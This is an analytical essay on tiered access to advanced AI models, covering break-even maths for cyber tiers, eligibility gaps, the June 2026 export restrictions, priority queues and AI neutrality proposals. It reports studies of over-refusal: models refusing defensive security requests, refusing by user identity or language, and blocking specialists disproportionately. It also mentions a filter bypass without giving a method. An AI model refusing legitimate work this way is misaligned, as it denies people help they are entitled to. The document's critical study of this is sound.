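Here q is the share of entrants who are malicious, B is the benefit per honest user and H is the harm each malicious user would cause with the model. The uplift u is the fraction of H that depends on having this model instead of the best alternative. It is 1 if the attacker could cause no harm without the model and 0 if another model would work equally well.

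Suppose, using invented numbers, that B = 1 and H = 500, so one malicious user with full uplift does as much harm as 500 honest users do good. If 10,000 people enter the tier and one in 1,000 is malicious, the honest users produce 9,990 units of benefit and the ten malicious users cause 5,000 units of harm, so opening the tier does more good than harm. If one in 100 is malicious, the benefit falls only slightly, to 9,900, but the harm rises to 50,000.

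The next table gives the net benefit per entrant for different values of the uplift.

| Share of malicious entrants | u = 1 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.001 | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.95 |
| q = 0.01 | −4.01 | −1.51 | +0.49 |

With q = 0.001, opening the tier pays whatever the uplift. With q = 0.01, it pays only if u is below about 0.2. The break-even share of malicious entrants is:

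q = B ÷ (B + H · u)

With full uplift, the break-even share of malicious entrants is 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. A check that reduces their share from 1% to 0.1% can therefore make the tier worthwhile, even if it also turns away some honest applicants.

When rivals catch up, both u and B fall, because B must also mean the benefit over the best alternative, and a rival model helps honest users too. The fall in u alone would seem to favour opening a tier, according to the table, but if B falls by the same proportion, the reductions cancel out and the decision depends on q and H as before. Rival models are a reason to open a tier only if attackers can switch to them more easily than defenders can. That may well be true of open-weight models, since a bank's security rules could forbid a model that a criminal would download.

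Providers can also lower H, the harm from a mistaken approval, without having to detect every user who lies. Defense Access does this by blocking most complete attacks, and a product that returns only a list of suggested patches goes further. These limits also reduce B, but a hospital that only wants its software repaired may lose little.

Rare cases can account for most of the average harm. If 99 of 100 malicious users steal a little money and one shuts down a power grid, the average depends almost entirely on that one. A provider that estimated H from ordinary cybercrime would underestimate it and open the tier too readily. A separate, stricter tier for capabilities that could be used to attack critical systems therefore makes sense, even if very few people apply to it.

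Nobody has directly measured any of the four terms for a working tier. Glasswing's counts of flaws are evidence about B, but they don't measure how many attacks the fixes prevented. The differential access paper acknowledged that there were no detailed studies of AI-enabled attacks from which to estimate H. Epoch AI's lag gives a rough idea of u in months, but there is no agreed way to convert months into harm.

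q, the share of a tier's members who are malicious, would be the most useful term to measure, and audits could narrow the estimate. If a provider investigated 300 randomly chosen members of a tier and found no malicious ones, it could be about 95% confident that q was below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing that q was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 investigations. Both figures hold only if investigators would recognise a malicious user, including one who had so far asked only innocent questions.

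## Who is shut out, and who decides?

A provider can treat an honest user unfairly by refusing her the tier that her work requires or by blocking requests that her tier allows. A better classifier helps only with the wrongful blocks, because refusals depend on the eligibility rules and on whoever applies them. An audit of a tier's members can't count the honest people who never got in, though it can reveal dishonest members.

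### Whom the eligibility rules leave out

Suppose the engineer with the flawed server code leaves the retailer to test systems on her own. Her skills haven't changed, but as an individual she can apply only for Daybreak Blue at OpenAI or Defense Access at Anthropic, and neither covers exploit development. She needs a paid plan for Anthropic's programme, and she needs a physical identity document. A refugee who fled without a passport or someone with only a digital licence would struggle to meet the identity requirement.

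If she registered a company, she would have to wait a year and hire at least one certified tester to meet Anthropic's conditions for a small testing firm. A recent public credit for discovering a flaw would be enough instead, but it must be in the firm's name, so flaws she found earlier as an individual might not count. She would also have to confirm that the firm runs background checks, even if she were its only employee.

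Providers have reasons to prefer organisations. A firm has staff who may notice a colleague's misuse, clients who can complain and a reputation to lose. In the earlier invented example, one malicious user does as much harm as 500 honest users do good. If 50 of 10,000 independent testers are malicious, admitting them all produces 9,950 units of benefit and 25,000 of harm. On these figures, the provider should refuse everyone, although 99.5% of the applicants are honest.

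More evidence about each person can let in some of the honest testers who would otherwise be shut out. Suppose 3,000 of the testers have been publicly credited with finding a flaw, and only three of those are malicious. Admitting this group produces 2,997 units of benefit and 1,500 of harm, so the benefit exceeds the harm, but 6,953 honest testers without a credit remain shut out. Anthropic takes this approach when it accepts alternative evidence from small firms. It similarly lets operators of critical infrastructure cite their legal security duties instead of an audit certificate. The weakest part of its rules seems to be that it accepts no such evidence from individuals who want Red Team Access, although they can also earn public credit for finding a flaw.

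### Organisations outside the United States

The early restricted programmes also left out most of the world. In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, Gorsky (2026) found no African government, network operator or university among the early organisations with access to Mythos. Gorsky argued that no decision by an African state could change this, because a private American company chose the members.

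That argument has weakened since October, when Anthropic opened Defense Access to applications. The published rules for that tier include no nationality requirement, so a bank in Nairobi can apply on the same terms as one in New York. Nationality could still matter in the top tier, because Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. The other obstacle Gorsky describes, a shortage of staff, remains. A list of flaws is of little use to an organisation with nobody to fix them, and Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in 2023, compared with 482,985 in the United States.

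Governments have also tried to sort whole countries into tiers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an American rule of January 2025 that put the parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control. The rule gave 18 close allies preferential access, almost completely shut out countries under arms embargoes, and limited how much computing power everyone else could import. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

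In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) take the more radical view that access to AI is a right. They argue that companies train models on knowledge the public produced, so the public has a claim to the results. They point out that the European Union's AI Act places duties on providers but gives citizens no right of access. They are mainly concerned with price and scarce energy, and their argument is persuasive in the case of a student who can't afford a tutor. It is less persuasive for exploit development, because contributing to the training data doesn't entitle anyone to a tool that endangers other people.

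### How an average hides the people who get blocked

Users who already have access can still face very different treatment. Suppose, with assumed numbers, that 5% of a provider's users are security or biology specialists and that its classifiers block something in 81% of their sessions. Everyone else has a block in 1% of sessions. If all users have equally many sessions, the overall rate is:

0.05 × 81% + 0.95 × 1% = 4.05% + 0.95% = 5%

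A company could truthfully report that 95% of sessions ran without a block, even though the specialists who most needed the model could hardly use it. Those specialists would account for 81% of all blocked sessions. If the company removed every block on everyone else, the overall block rate would fall only from 5% to about 4%.

A trusted tier can lower the average block rate while some specialists are still blocked as often as before. Suppose the tier admits four fifths of the specialists and cuts their block rate to 1%. The remaining specialists, who are 1% of all users, still have blocks in 81% of their sessions. The overall rate falls from 5% to 1.8%, which looks like a success and makes the provider less likely to notice the freelancers and new firms it refused. The provider would notice them if it also reported the rates separately by occupation and tier.

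Refusals can be just as uneven within one profession. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models while defending live systems in an American competition. The models refused 12.2% overall, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none of those about reading logs.

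The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of the others. The requests that mentioned permission may have involved riskier tasks, so Campbell and colleagues removed the claims and sent the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Judging by the percentages, only about 130 requests mentioned permission, so this amounts to roughly ten fewer refusals. The models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. The result still suggests a reason to record permission in the account, as tiers do, since a model may treat a claim in the prompt as a trick.

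### Do refusals depend on who is asking?

Some recent studies have tested whether a user's identity changes the answer a model gives. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open-weight models 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics and asked for short completions. In some versions the user first stated an identity, such as being a Black man who works in sales, and in others the user stated no identity but wrote in African American, Singaporean or standard American English. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, but Google's Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White.

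Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety filters that react to explicit mentions of race, but there may be another cause. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma might have replied that way because the prompt was an unfinished sentence, rather than for safety reasons. The treatment was still unequal because the user got no answer, but loosening a safety filter might not correct it.

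They also report that writing in dialect almost eliminated refusals, but most of that improvement came from leaving out the statement of identity. There were 630 evasions when the user said he was Black, compared with 116 for African American English and 95 for standard English without a stated identity. Only Singaporean English, with 16 evasions, did clearly better than standard English.

A user's apparent politics can also affect refusals. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.6% of political questions when the user's profile suggested they were conservative, 1.6 times the rate for liberal profiles. The gap between racial groups was wider, at 17 percentage points compared with 13 for ideology. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured refusals by the group named in the request rather than by who was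 asking, and all the models it covered refused most often when the request named Jews or Muslims.

The language of a request strongly affects whether models refuse it, but the effect doesn't consistently favour English speakers. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about social groups in English and none in Swahili. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested three open models on harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. The table shows the share the models refused in five of the languages tested.

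| Language | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 14.3% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| Bengali | 5.2% | 44.3% | 20.8% |
| Chinese | 8.6% | 10.2% | 5.9% |
| Czech | 7.0% | 47.9% | 11.3% |
| Dutch | 14.6% | 38.9% | 4.8% |

Of the five languages, Amharic got the most wrongful refusals from Llama and the fewest from Olmo, so a provider can't assume that one model's pattern applies to another. Training can also reduce these errors. After safety training in many languages, Llama's rate of wrongful refusals fell from 25.0% to zero for Amharic and from 22.0% to 4.9% for Basque, which wasn't included in that training.

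Classifiers can also learn to treat the use of a particular language as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight prompt classifier, explains that this can happen if developers treat languages other than English mainly as ways to disguise harmful requests. The classifier's developers included harmless and harmful examples in 46 languages to prevent this. Speakers of languages other than English may also get less protection from harmful answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in those languages.

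These studies show that refusals can vary by identity and language, but none of them tested the classifiers that enforce OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers. A provider would have to measure its own classifiers to find out whether their refusals vary in the same way.

### Why equal rules can produce unequal errors

Using the same classifier and threshold for everyone can still be unfair. If the classifier was trained on fewer examples in one language, it may give harmless requests in that language higher scores than similar requests in other languages.

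Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful requests average 2 in both language A and language B, while harmless requests average −3 in A and −2 in B. The provider blocks every request that scores above 0. The table compares that rule with one that sets a higher threshold for B.

| | Language A, threshold 0 | Language B, threshold 0 | Language B, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
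| Harmless requests blocked | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Harmful requests blocked | 97.7% | 97.7% | 84.1% |

With equal thresholds, speakers of B get about 17 times as many false positives. Raising their threshold removes that difference, but the classifier then misses about 16% of harmful requests in B instead of 2%. Attackers could notice this and translate their requests into B. With this classifier, the provider can't have both equal thresholds and equal false-positive rates. Only a classifier that separates harmless from harmful requests better in B would resolve the conflict.

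A classifier can have the same error rate for everyone and still burden some users more than others. If it wrongly blocks 0.5% of everyone's harmless requests, a person who sends 200 a day is wrongly blocked about once a day, and a person who sends two a day is wrongly blocked about once every 100 days. Full-time professionals would therefore notice the problem long before casual users did.

### What users give up in privacy

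Identity checks can correct some of these errors, but they reduce privacy. A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym has to reveal her legal name to the provider. Her prompts may also describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which would make them valuable to a thief if the provider stores them. A power company outside the US that wants Specialized Access must explain its most sensitive tests to an American company, which reviews the application with the US government. The power company might reasonably decide not to apply because it would have to disclose too much.

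Large customers can avoid some of this by getting an exemption from data retention, but a freelancer is unlikely to get one. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the 30-day storage period for Fable "carries real costs for us with customers".

Stored data can also help honest users. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes reviewing related conversations on a flagged account, because a longer history helps distinguish persistent abuse from legitimate security work. A provider that deleted all conversations immediately would have to judge more requests on their text alone. The loss of privacy is easier to justify if the provider uses the records to clear honest users as well as to catch abusers.

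### What can a refused user do?

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and recommends this mainly to people whose circumstances have changed or who have stronger evidence. Reapplying helps a firm that uploaded an expired certificate, but not a freelance engineer who wants Red Team Access, because individuals are not eligible for it.

The company can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its rules don't include an appeal for members who think the company misread their activity. This gap is more serious than the lack of an appeal for applicants, because a security firm that is already a member may have built its services around the model and promised results to clients.

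OpenAI tells approved users to contact its support staff if their defensive work gets blocked. It asks them to send the exact message, the time and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. OpenAI can then investigate the specific error instead of asking users to prove their identity again. But OpenAI still judges complaints about its own blocks, and it doesn't promise an answer by a given date.

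A proper appeal would need a stated reason, a reviewer who didn't make the original decision and a deadline. Providers may be reluctant to give detailed reasons because an attacker could use them to improve the next attempt. But telling a firm that its proof of authorisation was inadequate wouldn't reveal how the provider's classifiers detect attacks.

### The government restrictions of June 2026

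In June 2026, even approved customers learned that their access depended on a decision by someone other than the provider. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the government, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans, it switched both models off for everyone.

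According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had described the evidence only verbally. The concern was the method that Amazon researchers had used to get round Fable 5's filters. Anthropic complied, but argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

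Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A Harvard Law Review blog essay expressed more doubt, because export law controls the release of an item to a foreign person, and a user of Fable receives its answers, not the model. The letter nevertheless required a licence for the models themselves.

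On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, put the number of partners at about 20, and The Next Web (2026) reported that officials approved the partners one by one. This went further than the voluntary review, which hadn't involved choosing customers. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wider release but said it shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

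Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the version with more safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than a classifier screening requests from the general public.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | A small group of partners | Not released |
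| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Some US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| 1–8 July | Public | Some US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| From 9 July | Public | Some US organisations | Public |

The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day with the new classifier. Foreign nationals regained access, but programmers everywhere had more requests wrongly blocked. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's general release on 9 July also followed government approval, after talks involving the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director.

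The withdrawal probably did little to hinder attackers, since other public models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, but it certainly affected defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and usually had no contractual remedy. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If providers built such checks, Americans would also have to provide documents, even when a restriction was aimed at foreigners.

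### Company, government or independent control?

The case for company control is that a provider knows how its model behaves, sees attempts at misuse first and can change a classifier without new legislation. Anthropic trained, tested and released its replacement classifier within three weeks of the order. But a provider also earns money from access, so it has a reason to play down weaknesses, and it loses little when it wrongly refuses a freelancer. Different companies can also reach different decisions about the same person without explaining why.

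A government can bind every company to the same rules, and voters can hold it accountable. It may also know about planned attacks that no provider could detect. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants the law to set a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", with equal rules for all leading developers.

The June restrictions met few of those conditions. The government published no criteria, and it treated two companies differently within two weeks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. These criticisms of how the government used its power are convincing,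 but they don't show that companies should have the final say, because a company is hardly a neutral judge of whether a flaw in its own product justifies a recall.

If the American government decides who gets access, foreign users can't vote in its elections, and its officials have little reason to put their needs first. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on equipment they control and keep open-weight models as a backup. Nobody can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded, but many of the best open-weight models come from China, whose government could restrict later versions.

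Under independent control, a body that neither sells models nor answers to a single administration would make some of the decisions. Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Such a tester could have checked whether Amazon's method gave attackers anything new before the government took a model away from millions of users. It would need well-paid specialists and early access to models, and whoever funded it or appointed its leaders could influence its decisions.

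An international body could address the nationality problem more directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies form a partnership to train a leading model and share access to it. The proposal is based partly on fairness, since everyone bears some of the risk of AI and should share the benefits. Members' citizens could use the model through a central service, or the partnership could give copies to licensed organisations in each country. Another government would find it harder to switch off local copies overnight, but each copy would give thieves another place to steal the model. Countries outside the partnership would still depend on its decisions.

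The three kinds of control can work together because some decisions are more urgent than others. A company can best stop a suspicious request within seconds. An independent reviewer has time to hear a complaint from a refused firm. A government may need to act within hours during an attack, before a full hearing could be held. The law could allow this but make the order expire after, say, 14 days unless an independent body confirmed it. Under such a rule, the June order would have lapsed on 26 June, five days before Fable 5 returned, unless the government had been able to defend its evidence to that body.

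## Should some requests be served first?

When more requests arrive than a provider's chips can handle, the provider must choose which to answer first, and it can charge for higher priority. Priority is therefore a kind of access tier that changes how soon an answer arrives, or how many answers a customer can get, without changing the customer's permissions or safeguards.

### How providers ration capacity

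Rate limits cap how much a customer can use in a given period. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, they help prevent abuse, manage capacity and share resources fairly. The standard tiers for business customers are Start, Build and Scale. A Start customer can spend $500 a month and get up to 100,000 output tokens a minute from the Fable models, while a Scale customer can spend $200,000 a month and get up to 800,000 tokens a minute. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so a Start customer using the maximum output rate would reach the monthly spending cap in about two hours.

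Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* explains that the company assigns these tiers automatically and that customers can ask for higher limits once they use half of their current ones. Customers can't buy a higher tier. Anthropic looks at usage history and account standing, which makes it harder for a fraudster to send a flood of requests from a new account. It also means that a new startup may get lower limits than an established competitor paying the same price per token.

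Customers can pay for faster answers. Fast mode on Fable 5.2 costs twice the standard price and is up to 2.5 times as fast. Suppose an answer of 2,000 tokens normally takes 40 seconds. At the full speed-up it takes 16 seconds, and the output costs 16 cents instead of 8. The customer pays 8 cents to save 24 seconds, or $12 per hour saved. That is a low price if an engineer is waiting for the answer, but a waste if she is away from her desk. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported a higher price for fast mode on the older Opus 4.6, up to six times the standard rate.

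Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that the feature mainly makes the model write faster and does much less to make it start sooner, so it doesn't necessarily move a request up the queue. The French company Mistral does sell a place in the queue through its *Priority Tier*, which puts eligible requests ahead of standard ones when load is high. Anthropic had a similar tier but now honours only existing commitments, according to its *Service tiers*.

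OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises faster and steadier output, even at peak demand, from a service that was called Priority processing until 30 July. However, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, the company may move some of a customer's requests to standard service, at the standard price, if fast service is already slow and the customer's traffic is growing too quickly.

Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic charges half the standard price for batch processing, which returns answers later. eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* lists that OpenAI model's output tokens at $25 per million for batch work, $50 for standard service and $100 for fast mode. One customer can therefore pay four times as much as another for the same model, depending only on speed.

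### Who kept Fable 5 when capacity was short

Subscription use is harder to ration because customers pay a fixed price. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it expected demand to be high and hard to predict. It planned to include the model in most paid plans for two weeks, then charge subscribers by use until it had enough capacity to include the model again. The government order interrupted that plan after three days. Once Fable 5 was back, Anthropic extended the period of included access several times, finally to 19 July.

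From 20 July, it let customers on Max plans and premium Team seats use up to half of their weekly limits on Fable 5. Those on the cheaper Pro plan and standard Team seats got a single $100 credit, enough for two million output tokens at Fable 5's price, and had to pay by use after that.

Capacity doesn't fully explain the outcome. Willison (2026) argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had made it untenable to remove Fable 5 from every subscription. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* also pointed to competition, since OpenAI's model performed similarly at a third of the cost. If they are right, a rival's release restored Fable 5 for subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, but not for those paying $20. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the same split now applies to Fable 5.2, apart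 from temporary launch offers, and free users can't use any Fable model.

### What priority does to everyone else

A simple queue model shows what people without priority lose. Requests arrive at random at one server, which is busy 90% of the time. Service times are exponential and average one second, so most requests are short and a few are long. However long a request has been running, it still needs another second on average.

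A new arrival finds the server busy 90% of the time, so it waits an average of 0.9 seconds for the current request to finish. It also waits for everyone ahead of it. With 0.9 arrivals per second and a mean wait of W seconds, the queue holds 0.9W requests on average, each needing one second. First come, first served therefore gives:

W = 0.9 + 0.9W, so W = 9 seconds

Now suppose a third of the requests have priority. The server finishes the request it is working on, then takes priority requests before any others:

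Priority: P = 0.9 + 0.3P, so P = 0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.3 seconds

Ordinary: R = 0.9 + 0.3P + 0.6R + 0.3R, so R ≈ 12.9 seconds

An ordinary request waits for the priority requests already in the queue (0.3P), the ordinary ones ahead of it (0.6R) and the priority requests that arrive while it is waiting (0.3R). The average wait over all requests is still 9 seconds (one third of 1.3 plus two thirds of 12.9). The server does the same work in a different order, so the time saved by priority customers is added to other customers' waits.

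| Share of requests with priority | Priority wait | Ordinary wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 s | 9 s |
| 1% | 0.9 s | 9.1 s | 9 s |
| One third | 1.3 s | 12.9 s | 9 s |
| Two thirds | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 9 s |
| 90% | 4.7 s | 47.4 s | 9 s |
| All | 9 s | – | 9 s |

As more customers buy priority, the rest wait longer and have more reason to buy it too. If everyone buys it, everyone waits 9 seconds, as they did without it.

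These figures aren't forecasts, because real AI servers work on many requests at once and a long coding task can take thousands of times longer than a short question. The average also stays the same only if priority requests take as long as the others. But the basic trade-off applies to any overloaded server that lets some requests go first.

### Net neutrality and the startup case

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms, without blocking or slowing some of it or selling websites faster delivery. A company that sells both internet access and phone service, for example, has a reason to slow down a rival's internet calls. The law professor Tim Wu proposed the principle in 2003. The US adopted federal rules again in 2024, but by August 2026 Bode was calling net neutrality dead there in *Net neutrality stories*. California has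 had its own law since 2018. Britain still requires equal treatment, though Broadband Breakfast's *Major U.K. ISP Calls for End to U.K.’s Net Neutrality Rules* (2026) describes a study, paid for by Virgin Media O2, that argues the British rules hold back investment and AI.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes a similar rule for companies that sell access to AI models. The rule would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers" in price, speed, rate limits and access to new versions. The provider's own applications and the companies it has invested in would count as customers. Providers could still charge more for faster service. The Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains that they could sell different levels of service but not discriminate among customers who buy the same level.

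Their main example is Windsurf, a startup that makes an AI coding tool. By April 2025 it had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and its default model was based on Anthropic's Claude. In May, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. Within a month, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose direct access to some Claude models in five days or less. A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors. The sale to OpenAI never closed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another company then bought what remained of the startup.

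Anthropic also sells Claude Code, which competes with Windsurf. Whether or not this motivated the decision, other startups were alarmed because they buy from a supplier that can copy their product and then stop serving them. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 88% of business spending on access to models.

Customers can switch providers, though. OpenAI's share of that spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, which suggests that leaders don't stay in front for long. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that even a few months of dominance can have lasting effects. Windsurf's experience partly supports them, since it offered other companies' models and still lost users. But much of the damage came from Windsurf getting only five days' notice. A law requiring several months' notice would have reduced the damage without forcing Anthropic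 to serve a rival indefinitely.

### Measuring unequal service

A provider can also hurt a competitor without cutting it off. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) are more concerned with this more gradual harm, in which rivals get slightly slower service, more errors or late access to new features. A customer would have trouble proving unfair treatment because it can't see how the provider orders its queue.

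Their rules would apply only to a provider that had become a gatekeeper. A regulator would look for three triggers:

- Many products depend on the provider's model and would be costly to move to another.
- The model has kept a lead over close substitutes on qualities that customers pay for.
- The provider has expanded into applications that compete with its own customers.

After designation, auditors would compare the service the provider's own applications get with the service outside customers get, holding region, load and price tier constant. They would flag gaps of more than about 15% that last for seven days without a documented reason. Suppose the slowest 5% of requests take at least 4 seconds in the provider's coding tool and at least 4.8 seconds in a rival's. The gap is 20%, so the auditors would investigate. If 0.5 seconds of the difference came from the rival's servers being further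 away, the remaining gap would be 7.5% and the provider would pass.

That adjustment is fair because an application running beside the model will naturally be faster. But it also gives the provider something to dispute, and a provider could keep a permanent gap of 14% without being flagged. That gap is a noticeable handicap for a tool that calls a model hundreds of times during one task.

Besanson and Celani would also require logs of how a model chooses between outside services. If a user asks an AI agent to book a hotel, the log would list the booking services it could have used, the one it chose and any commercial deal that affected the choice. Auditors could then check whether the agent chooses the AI provider's partners more often than their prices and quality justify.

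These tests are more practical than a general ban on unfairness, but Besanson and Celani report no measurements of an actual provider. Which companies would meet the triggers is also unclear. GPT-5.6 Sol matched Fable 5 at a lower price within weeks, which weakened the case that Anthropic had a lasting lead, although a startup would still have had to rebuild and retest its product to switch. Ramzanali and Rajan avoid having to decide which companies qualify by covering every company that offers a model, including small ones with no power over anybody.

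### Can neutrality coexist with safety tiers?

A rule against unjust discrimination should let providers treat a verified defender and an anonymous user differently when both ask for a working exploit, because the identity check changes the likely harm of answering. If both ask for help renaming a variable, verification doesn't affect safety, and the rule should require equal treatment. Providers therefore have to compare users separately for each kind of request. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their cybersecurity tiers under such a rule, but they would need another reason to give verified defenders faster answers to ordinary questions.

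A harder case is two verified security firms with the same accreditation and the same kind of clients, one of which sells a code scanner that competes with Anthropic's. If Anthropic approves only the other firm, it should have to explain why. It helps to check whether a provider follows its own conditions. Anthropic doesn't accept outside security products that let customers write their own prompts, and its own scanning product follows the same rule. So although the rule could look like a way to hold back competitors, the safety explanation for it holds up.

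Ramzanali and Rajan intend to allow exceptions for security risks, but their sample law words the exception badly. Read literally, it says only that nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". It should say that a provider may protect against such activity, even when that means treating customers differently. The word "unreasonable" in the main rule would probably protect a well-run safety tier anyway, but a provider that could be sued by any rejected applicant would want the exception rewritten.

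The proposed law would also make providers publish their policies on refusing service and giving priority. This would help honest applicants more than attackers, as long as providers didn't have to disclose the details of how their classifiers detect misuse.

### Is a ban on copying a safeguard?

Anthropic also uses Fable 5's classifiers to try to stop distillation, the training of rival models on Claude's answers. It says that it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries, and that someone could release the copies without proper safeguards. This is a safety concern because a copy without filters would give everyone the abilities that the tiers are meant to restrict.

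The same block also protects Anthropic's sales, even against a rival with excellent safeguards. Anthropic could try to block only the copying of dangerous subjects, but models learn a lot about hacking from ordinary programming, so a narrow block would leave a gap. A broad block is therefore defensible on safety grounds, though we can't tell from this whether safety or sales matters more to the company.

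The safeguard on AI development is more suspect. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that at launch the safeguard degraded Fable 5's answers about building cutting-edge AI. Helping a rival build a better model could create risks, but many of the same risks arise from helping Anthropic's own researchers.

The Vanderbilt proposal doesn't mention distillation. Its exceptions let a provider refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries, which would cover some of the labs Anthropic worries about, but courts would have to decide whether a provider could refuse an American or European rival. A sensible rule would let providers block bulk copying by anyone, but not cut off a customer's ordinary use because a competitor might buy that customer. Under that rule, Anthropic could have blocked OpenAI from training on Claude's answers through Windsurf, but could not have cut off Windsurf's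 programmers because of reports about a sale.

Startups also complain about copying, because a provider can see what customers send to its model and learn which products are worth imitating. The sample law would ban providers from using customers' private business information to compete with those customers. Providers that object to rivals learning from their models' answers are in a weak position to oppose this ban.

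### The providers' case

Providers can argue that fees for priority fund extra capacity. In the queue model, if the fees make the server 4% faster, ordinary requests wait about 8.7 seconds, compared with 9 seconds without priority or the extra capacity. If the provider added the same capacity without selling priority, ordinary requests would wait an average of 6.2 seconds, but somebody else would have to pay for the capacity.

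Earning a lot from priority can also give a provider less reason to relieve congestion. When the server is busy 90% of the time, priority for a third of requests saves each of them 7.7 seconds. At 50%, it saves them 0.4 seconds, and few customers would pay for that. Competition limits this problem, since customers who wait too long can leave, as Anthropic's subscribers might have done in July. Publishing actual waiting times for each tier would make leaving easier.

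Prices also sort requests by urgency, which a provider could not do by reading them. A company that can wait until morning chooses cheaper batch processing, which frees capacity for an engineer fixing a live fault. The provider doesn't have to check either claim, because anyone who exaggerates their urgency pays more. But what customers will pay depends on their budget as well as their urgency, so a bank's routine report can go ahead of a rural clinic's emergency.

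### Should urgent public uses go first?

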